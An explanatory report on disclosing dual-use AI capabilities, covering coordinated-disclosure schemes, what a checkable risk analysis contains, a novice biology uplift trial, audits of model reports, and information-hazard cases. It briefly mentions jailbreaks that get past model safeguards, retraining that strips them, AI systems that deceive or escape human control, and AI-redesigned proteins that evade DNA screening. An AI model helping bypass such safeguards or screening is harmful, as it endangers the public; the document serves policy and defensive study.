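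| Who can apply it? | Almost anyone with a finished model | Anyone with an easy tool and a plausible story | Skilled attackers, and beginners once someone packages the attack | People with laboratory skills and materials |
| Would defenders already know? | Large platforms would; many readers would not | Banks might know of the trick; the person who answers the phone may not | They know flaws exist, but often not which ones | Specialists know the general danger, but not each new design |
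| Does a fix exist? | Detection works in part | Detection is possible but hard to run on live calls | Usually, for each flaw | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment; screening of DNA orders can help |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly on one platform, slowly among readers | Slowly, across many businesses and households | Often by automatic update, but slowly in old equipment | Screening through the companies that make DNA; vaccines only person by person |

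The voice example shows why social weaknesses are hard to repair. Criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. People would not want to give up that habit, because it nearly always serves them well. Software might recognise the fake, but running it could mean monitoring private calls, paying for a lot of computing and interrupting ordinary conversations with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to select the fakes it misses. When the GROVER team filtered out the articles that its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

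Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not by itself a case for secrecy. They also didn't weight the factors, so two careful people could agree on everything in the table and still disagree about whether to publish.

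A warning discloses much less than a research paper, and its main benefit is to raise the alarm. Shevlane and Dafoe thought a warning would be redundant where a technology has one obvious misuse, and more valuable where it identifies one of many hidden weaknesses. By that standard, OpenAI's general warning about fake text had little value. Howard's experience counts against this conclusion. Defenders can know about a danger in principle and still do nothing about it, as when people ignored Howard on language models until OpenAI demonstrated one.

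### Flaws that have owners

The comparison with software disclosure works best for a model that finds flaws in other people's programs. If a model finds forty flaws in hospital record software, each one is in code that somebody maintains, so the model's developer can report them one at a time, set deadlines and publish the details after the repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a Mythos model, applied this reasoning on a large scale.

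The capability cannot be patched in this way. After the company repairs all forty flaws, the model can search for others, and the next version of the software may introduce new ones. The developer can restrict access to its own model, but it cannot stop a rival from training an equally capable one.

A researcher can set a date for disclosing a single software flaw, but nobody can schedule the end of a delay in releasing an AI capability, because it ends when someone else builds a comparable model or steals the laboratory's. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold information but not a decision to release it. This favours waiting when the laboratory is unsure. But waiting only helps if defenders use the time, and a laboratory without a deadline may never reconsider.

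Even single flaws have become harder to manage. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that patches are often easy to make and easy to spread. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a monthly record. The security company Dream saw an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw became public. Companies took much longer to respond, with the median time to patch a critical flaw rising from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon's annual report. If Verizon counts from the patch's release, Project Zero's 30-day interval ends before half of these companies have installed the patch.

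*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) highlights an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI has upset the balance between finding software flaws and repairing them. She wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair. In her account, most software flaws still have owners and can be repaired, but the owners cannot keep up.

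### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts the software disclosure procedure so that people report a model's capability as well as the flaws it finds. The adapted procedure has three roles: finders, a coordinator and defenders.

Finders of dual-use capabilities include the model's developer, outside testers under contract, independent researchers and government evaluators. In 2024, they had several reasons to keep quiet. Companies feared that a leak would expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. A tester might break the law by confirming a result, for example if a model worked out classified information about nuclear weapons. Many AI company employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no law protected them as whistleblowers. The proposal therefore asks Congress to require reports from the leading developers within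 a set time and to give legal protection to those who report.

The coordinator would be a clearinghouse, preferably inside the US government. It would receive reports on a standard form, judge their importance and send them to the right agency. It would need technical expertise, independence and excellent security, and should collect only the detail needed to route each report. The proposal estimates that about 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for roughly $8 million. A clearinghouse for software flaws would have to be much larger, since Microsoft alone fixed more than 600 in a month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was already coordinating some work among AI companies, but in 2024 it was unclear how far they would share test results through it.

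Defenders are those who can do something about the danger. A warning about a cyber capability would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one about a biological capability to the health department. AI companies, cloud computing providers and DNA synthesis firms could also receive warnings. A government might test whether other models of similar size have the same capability. A cloud provider could refuse to host the model, and DNA synthesis firms could develop screening that does not rely only on a sequence's resemblance to known pathogens.

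In one imagined case, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws for infrastructure operators to patch. A year later, an adversary builds a comparable model and tries to use it against the United States, with minimal effect.

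### Whether early notice is enough

The imagined case is a good argument for early access to the model, but a weaker one for early notice. Protection comes from using the model to find flaws and getting operators to install the patches. If CISA knew only that the model was dangerous, and had neither access to it nor a list of its findings, it could prepare its staff and urge people to install existing updates. That would be useful, but it would provide much less protection than the imagined case describes.

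The story also assumes a year's lead and prompt repairs, though the patching figures from 2026 make the second doubtful. Open-source software often depends on volunteers who lack the time to fix every flaw, and some industrial equipment cannot be updated in the usual way. A private warning gives maintainers and equipment operators more time, but not the staff or money to use it.

For other capabilities, whether the premise holds depends even more on who receives the warning. A small number of DNA firms might tighten their screening fairly quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine would take far longer. Voice cloning would require thousands of businesses to change how they check a caller's identity, and it is hard to see how to warn them all without also alerting criminals. According to the proposal, no federal agency in 2024 was clearly responsible for AI systems that deceive people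 or act outside human control. The coordinator might have to track those risks itself until someone else took them on.

Defenders can act on early notice in some cases, mainly where a small group controls the remedy and can apply it before the capability spreads. These cases are a good reason to have a reporting channel, since passing on a warning takes little effort compared with the damage it might prevent. But a developer cannot assume that privately telling the government has dealt with the danger.

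### What the United States had adopted by October 2026

Under the 2024 proposal, Congress would have set up a stronger reporting system than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, with the existing system as a fallback. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*). On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which revived parts of the proposal in two separate schemes.

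Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly, and that the White House would not say which companies were taking part. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it removes duplicate reports, checks the rest, and passes those that qualify to the government's existing disclosure platform. It therefore speeds up ordinary coordinated disclosure, but it was not designed for a company that wants to report a dangerous new capability without pointing to a particular flaw.

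Security specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had mixed views of Gold Eagle a month after its launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, saw value in checking reports before they reach overworked maintainers. But she doubted that CERT/CC, which receives the reports, had enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. To handle software flaws, IBM and Red Hat had launched a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation had created Akrites, and the security firm Chainguard had created Athena.

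The order's other scheme is closer to the 2024 proposal. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could ask for this assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order set a 60-day deadline for the framework, which the government had not yet published when Gold reported in mid-July.

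The framework includes access to the model, so it could help defenders more than a warning would. But it is narrower than the proposal because it covers only cyber capabilities, leaves participation to the developer, and creates no reporting route for independent researchers or employees who disagree with their company. For example, a biologist who found that a model could help design a pathogen could not report the finding through it.

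Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that arrangements designed for cyber threats would not work for other kinds of AI misuse, and proposed a centre where government and companies could share threat information. She cited the government's decision on 12 June, ten days after the order, to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman wrote that the two sides had improvised the rules without a standard process or an agreed set of facts.

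In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still asking the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

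## What a risk analysis must contain for others to check it

To decide how seriously to take a warning about a model, an agency needs to see how the developer reached its conclusions. A risk analysis that others can check has eight parts: a threat model, evidence of the capability, a comparison with what people can already do, error rates, a description of the safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk, a statement of uncertainty, and a rule connecting the findings to the release decision. The earlier example of the model that finds flaws in hospital record software can illustrate these parts. All the figures for it are invented.

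### The threat model

A threat model describes an actor, a goal, the actor's resources and a path to harm. In the hospital example, the actor might be a criminal gang with two competent programmers and no inside contacts. The gang might use the AI model to find a flaw in the record software, break in, lock the records and demand a ransom.

Without a threat model, readers cannot tell whether the company ran the right tests. A test of whether the AI can find flaws in practice programs is somewhat relevant to the gang, but much less so to a resentful employee who already has a password. Readers also cannot see which attackers the company forgot. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two American non-profits, warned that a test team made up only of experts in complex cyberattacks might neglect simpler methods such as phishing. If the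 company publishes its threat models, a hospital's security staff can notice that phishing is missing.

### Evidence of the capability

Besides test results, the evidence should cover elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can reword their instructions, give the model software tools, let it attempt a task many times or allow it more computing time.

If the testers spend only an afternoon on the hospital model, give it one plain instruction, and it finds nothing, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers gave up early. A low score therefore needs a fuller account of how the testers tried to elicit the ability than a high score does. A high score shows that the model can do at least that well, provided it had not memorised the answers.

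The test set-up can change results greatly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models used directly with the same models inside scaffolds, software that organises a model's work. One scaffold splits a task into pieces and combines the answers. With it, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. TruthfulQA does not measure misuse, but a test of hacking or biology could be just as sensitive to its set-up, and readers cannot rule that out unless they know the set-up.

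Readers also need to know which version of the model the company tested, and whether its safeguards were on. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that a model tested only with its safeguards on can appear less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. If the company ran ten tests and published the seven least worrying, the published results could all be accurate and still understate the risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to disclose what limited publication and how they dealt with the risk of unreported results.

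### The comparison with existing means

For a single threat model, the marginal risk, or the risk the model adds, is:

N × (p1 − p0) × H

N is the number of attempts over some period, p1 is the share that succeed with the model, p0 is the share that succeed without it, and H is the average harm per success.

Suppose gangs make 200 attempts a year to break into hospital record systems, and the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. Successful break-ins then rise from two to six a year. If each costs a hospital $2 million, the four extra break-ins make the marginal risk $8 million a year.

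If the company publishes only the 3%, readers who know there are 200 attempts can work out that six will succeed, but not how many of those successes are due to the model.

| Success rate without the model | Successes the model adds, out of 200 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 2% | 2 |
| 3% | 0 |

The published figure is consistent with every row. The model adds between zero and six successes if it does not lower anyone's chance of success, but it could reduce the total if it sometimes misleads its users.

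The company also has to decide what "without the model" means. If gangs using last year's model succeed 2.5% of the time, the new model adds one success compared with last year's model but four compared with no model. Both figures are correct, and an analysis should report both, because the smaller one alone has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of successive GPT-2 releases.

The formula also assumes that the model changes only the success rate, but an easy tool might attract new attackers. If attempts rose from 200 to 300, there would be nine successes instead of two, so the model would add seven. The model might also let gangs attack larger hospitals, and H would then need separate values with and without the model. The result covers only one threat model, so a company that adds up several still omits any it did not think of.

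### Error rates

Readers need the model's false-alarm rate to judge how much skill it replaces. If the hospital model reports forty flaws and experts confirm thirty, a quarter of its reports are false alarms. An attacker has to separate these from the real flaws, which a skilled gang could do but a beginner might not be able to.

The grading can also be wrong. Many tests use a second AI model to grade the answers because experts are slow and expensive. If the grader accepts many plausible but wrong answers, the score will overstate what the tested model can do. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how closely human graders agreed, or whether anyone compared the automatic grader with human ones.

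### Safeguards and the remaining risk

Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block them, and checks on who opens an account. A company might announce that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, but readers cannot interpret that figure without knowing who wrote the requests. If staff wrote them in plain English, the figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who copies a jailbreak (wording that gets past safeguards) from a website.

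CDT and Data & Society noted that in earlier research, a test team's success depended largely on whether it could jailbreak the model, and that working jailbreaks for released models are generally easy to find. They wanted developers to teach testers about jailbreaks and to test models in the form customers will use, with the same filters and tools. They also warned that customers who retrain a model can accidentally remove its safeguards, even when the data looks harmless.

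The remaining risk is the marginal risk once the safeguards are in place. Suppose the hospital model's safeguards deny help to half of the 200 attackers, who then succeed at the old rate of 1%, while the other half succeed at 3%. There are then four successes a year instead of two, so the remaining risk is two extra successes a year. If a jailbreak spreads among the gangs, the risk goes back up to four extra successes. Readers will overestimate the remaining risk if they know only how dangerous the model is without safeguards, and they cannot estimate it from a list of safeguards alone. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to reporting on models that companies use internally, covers both the safeguards and the risk that remains after them.

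### Uncertainty

If the company's 3% estimate comes from three successes in 100 trial attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the 1% baseline is exactly right, the model might add anywhere from zero to fifteen successful attacks a year. A reader who sees only "3%" can't work out how uncertain the estimate is.

Running more trials would narrow that range, but it would not reduce other uncertainties. The practice programs may be easier to attack than real hospital software, and the number of attempts may come from police records that miss many of them. A developer should say which figures it measured, which it took from elsewhere and which it guessed, so that readers can examine the weakest ones most closely.

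### The rule for release

A decision rule sets out which findings would lead the company to release the model, restrict it or withhold it. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the tests affected the decision. If the company would have released the hospital model whether the success rate was 3% or 30%, the testing was irrelevant to the release, however well the company did it.

The rule is most convincing if the company publishes it before getting the results, because a company that sets its limit afterwards can place it just above the model's score.

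### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift studies are the most direct way to estimate p1 and p0. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported what they described as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex work in a biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were given goals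 but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

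The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. If the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the group using them would occur about three times in four. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

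In the trial, p1 − p0 was about −1.4 percentage points. If the rate without models was 6.6%, the interval allows for between about ten fewer and about 21 more completions among 200 such people. The trial didn't measure N or H, and completing the exercise is not the same as causing harm.

Some other results favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was larger, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

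Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that language models helped was 85.5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, though alternative versions gave broadly similar estimates.

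The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, and it makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely under the trial's conditions. But it is not good evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were low, and they calculated that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

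The study's conditions also limit its conclusions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones, so 5.2% is not an estimate of an actual attack's success rate. All participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

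Newer models may help more. GPT-5 became available to the participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. The models in the trial had also performed strongly on biology tests, so this finding alone does not show that novices can now do the work. But a company releasing a model in late 2026 cannot cite the trial as evidence that its model gives little help, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

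The researchers made the trial easy to check. They registered the main measure before the trial began. After it ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group, they lowered the standard for success in virus production, and they disclosed this change. They also disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

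### NIST's draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has drafted general, voluntary guidance on such analyses in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). Its seven objectives range from anticipating misuse to publishing regular transparency reports. Developers would decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable, estimate their model's risk, and deploy the model only if the estimate falls within their limit.

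Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, commented on the draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They thought it was a good first step but had an important gap, because it told developers to estimate risk without explaining how. It didn't specify whether estimates should be numerical, who should make them, or how to combine several people's estimates.

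They also worried about what the tests measure. A model might do well on a test of weapons knowledge because it had memorised the questions, or it might have a real ability that users fail to draw out or benefit from. They recommended checking with uplift studies, threat modelling and monitoring after release.

Schuett and colleagues' most important criticism concerned the rule for release. They distinguished a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which combines a level of ability with the safeguards it requires. They argued that risk estimates are still too unreliable for a company to base release decisions on them, and that developers should mainly use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then test the model against those.

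Setting the limit as a capability threshold makes the final check easier, since outsiders can dispute a test score more readily than a probability of catastrophe. However, somebody still has to judge the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Unless the company publishes its reasons for choosing that level, readers can confirm that the model is below the threshold but not that the threshold is in the right place. GovAI's proposal of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would help because the company would have to write those reasons down.

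CDT and Data & Society similarly complained that the draft asked developers to document the limits they had chosen, but not how they had weighed risks, costs and benefits to arrive at them. The two groups feared that companies would overvalue the benefits of their own models. They added that staff have a strong incentive to choose the less alarming reading of an ambiguous result, and recommended consulting outside experts.

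The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. The draft's later progress is unclear. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, described the draft as still active as of August 2025.

### STREAM

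STREAM is narrower and more precise. McCaslin and colleagues designed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions or tasks, that measure chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- Threat relevance covers the threat model, the scores that would indicate or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with its answer.
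- Test construction covers the number and type of questions and how the developer graded the answers.
- Elicitation covers the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during testing, and the methods used to get good performance.
- Model performance covers typical and best scores, the uncertainty in them, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance covers how people did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense.
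- Interpretation covers the developer's conclusion, what results would have changed it, predictions about later models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

Readers can judge a risk analysis better if it states how much time the team had, because companies often test under commercial pressure, and a team with two days to interpret its results is more likely to miss something. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

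STREAM covers only some of what a risk analysis needs. It leaves out uplift studies, and comparing a model's benchmark score with an expert's is not the same as comparing p1 with p0. A model that beats virologists on a written test might add nothing to what a virologist could do, or it might help a beginner enormously. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard applies to the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a poor test.

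### How complete the published reports are

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had also co-written the standard. In most cases two of them scored each test separately, and they invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

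At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. OpenAI's report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. When the auditors took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, those examples at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met 8, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another's practices.

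None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of what results would have changed its conclusion. Readers need the last two to judge a finding that a model is safe enough. A low score might reflect weak testing, and a conclusion that no result could have changed gives little assurance that the model is safe.

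Reed and colleagues showed that missing details can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. When the test's makers later ran a harder version that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had mentioned the format it used, but not that an easier format might hide an improvement.

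Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the auditors added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

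The audit covered these reports because they were among the most detailed, so other companies probably did worse at the time. The three companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed and may have improved since.

More recent assessments cover more companies but are less precise. Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift trials, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find weaknesses.

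| Developer | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

These grades reflect both how well the companies assess risk and how fully they report it, so they are not comparable with the STREAM scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

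Incomplete reporting is also common in ordinary AI testing. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of published test results, 78% of the results omit at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test exactly. The collection covers mainly general benchmarks, for which the need to keep weapons information secret does not justify leaving out details.

### Whether numbers give false precision

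CDT and Data & Society warned that numerical results can give "a false sense of precision", especially when a test measures a harmless stand-in for the real danger. They recommended adding expert judgement, scenarios and consultation, whose subjectivity is easier to see.

The objection is strong for N and H. Nobody has a reliable count of the groups that might attempt a biological attack (N), and the harm from a successful attack (H) could range from a handful of deaths to a pandemic. Multiplying these two guesses by a carefully measured difference in success rates gives a figure that looks scientific but is still mostly guesswork. A developer can avoid this by publishing its measured rates with their intervals, giving a few scenarios for N and H, and not combining them all into one headline number.

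A risk analysis without numbers is still uncertain, and it is harder to check. If a company says its model gives "limited" help, one reader may imagine a 10% increase and another a doubling, and neither can show that the company is wrong. Expert judgement can also be wrong. Before the novice trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without language models and 27% of those with them would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A company relying on those predictions would have warned of a large effect that the trial did not find.

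Numbers are useful mainly because other people can change them. A hospital regulator who expects 1,000 attempts a year instead of 200 can put that figure into the formula and get 20 extra successes instead of four. If the company's conclusion still holds, the disagreement about attempts doesn't matter much. If it doesn't, the regulator knows to ask the company how it estimated the number of attempts.

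## Publishing when the details are themselves dangerous

A thorough risk analysis can also help an attacker. For others to check the hospital company's analysis, it has to describe a gang's most likely route into the record system, the steps at which the gang would fail without the model, and how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. A gang could use the same details to plan a break-in, and a better analysis would help it more. This is the best reply to critics who demand more detail from developers.

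The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories apply to risk analyses. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker has countless ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so experts who discuss their side's worst weaknesses can shorten the search.

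Bostrom catalogued the hazards of information without weighing them against its benefits, and he did not conclude that secrecy is usually right. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. This gives outsiders some reason to doubt insiders, including AI developers, who insist on secrecy.

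### Possibility, likelihood and method

A developer rarely has to choose between publishing a whole report and publishing nothing, because most reports contain details of different kinds.

| Kind of detail | In the hospital example | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility: that the model can do something | The model finds serious flaws in hospital record software | A reason to try |
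| Likelihood and severity: how often an attack would work and how bad it would be | With the model, a gang succeeds in 3% of attempts instead of 1%, and each success costs a hospital $2 million | A sense of which attacks pay |
| Method: how to do it | The location of each flaw and the steps for exploiting it | The attack itself, or most of it |

Many readers can make their decisions without the method. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for faster software updates needs to know how many break-ins the model might add, but not which line of the software is faulty. The software's maker does need to know, and the AI company can tell it privately.

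In May 2026, Anthropic described a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the flaw would have let an attacker host a fake website for a bank or email provider. Anthropic named the software, described the consequence and said that a patch was available, but withheld the technical details. This was enough for a company using wolfSSL to decide to update.

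### Where the separation fails

Naming the affected product sometimes reveals much of the method for finding the flaw. If a company announces that its model found a critical flaw in one small program, anyone with a comparable model knows which code to search. A patch reveals more, because a skilled attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Withholding technical details after a patch therefore mostly stops less skilled attackers and gives users a little more time to update.

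In other cases, specialists already have the tools to do something harmful but nobody has thought of using them that way, so a one-sentence description may be all they need. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and removing a paper's technical appendix does not reduce the risk.

Figures for likelihood and severity can create an attention hazard too. A table ranking ten ways into hospital networks by success rate would help a ministry set priorities, but a gang could use it to choose which one to try. The company could publish the combined rate, which shows the size of the problem, and give the ranking only to the hospitals.

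The separation also works less well for readers who doubt the company. A ministry that accepts the 3% figure can act on it, but a researcher who thinks it is too high needs the records of the trial attacks to check it, and those records contain the method.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued publicly in 2011 and 2012 about whether to publish dangerous details. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study human flu. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

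The board could only advise, so the decision was up to the authors and the journals, both under pressure from governments. Readers of the redacted papers would have known that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but they could not have checked the experiments. Laboratories that monitor bird flu would also have lost information about which mutations to look for. The board wanted the details shared privately with researchers who had a good reason to see them, but no system existed for deciding who qualified. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set one up quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

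In March, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The dispute delayed the details by some months, but both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The proposal to redact them failed partly because the people who needed the redacted details had no way to get them.

### The toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a small American company used its drug-discovery model to look for poisons. The model normally helped chemists avoid toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than those agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

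The published paper left out the new molecules. An advisory board had ruled on the flu papers but not on this one, so the authors and the journal had to decide what was safe to print. Readers could see the reasoning and general approach, and specialists could judge from experience whether such a search was plausible, but readers could not check whether the new molecules were as toxic as the model predicted.

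Only laboratory tests could have settled that question. The list of molecules would have added little evidence and might have helped a poisoner a lot, so the case for withholding it is unusually clear. The paper's idea was harder to contain, since a competent specialist could learn from it that ordinary drug-discovery tools might be used to design poisons. The authors published the idea anyway, to warn a field that had given little thought to misuse.

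The figure of 40,000 counts computer predictions, so it shows that misuse is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. An attacker would still have to make a molecule, which requires skill, equipment and ingredients. Established nerve agents were also already in the chemical literature.

### The protein designs

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project had a better arrangement for its withheld material. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software missed them. It could, though the team tested this only on a computer and did not make the proteins. The researchers privately told the software's developers, most of whom improved their products before publication. The updated software caught an average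 of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

The paper reported the study's design and the detection rates before and after the repairs, but the authors placed the sensitive data and code under tiered access. *Science* accepted this arrangement and decided with the authors what to withhold. Researchers who want the material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who they are and why they want it, then decides whether to grant access. More dangerous material requires more checks.

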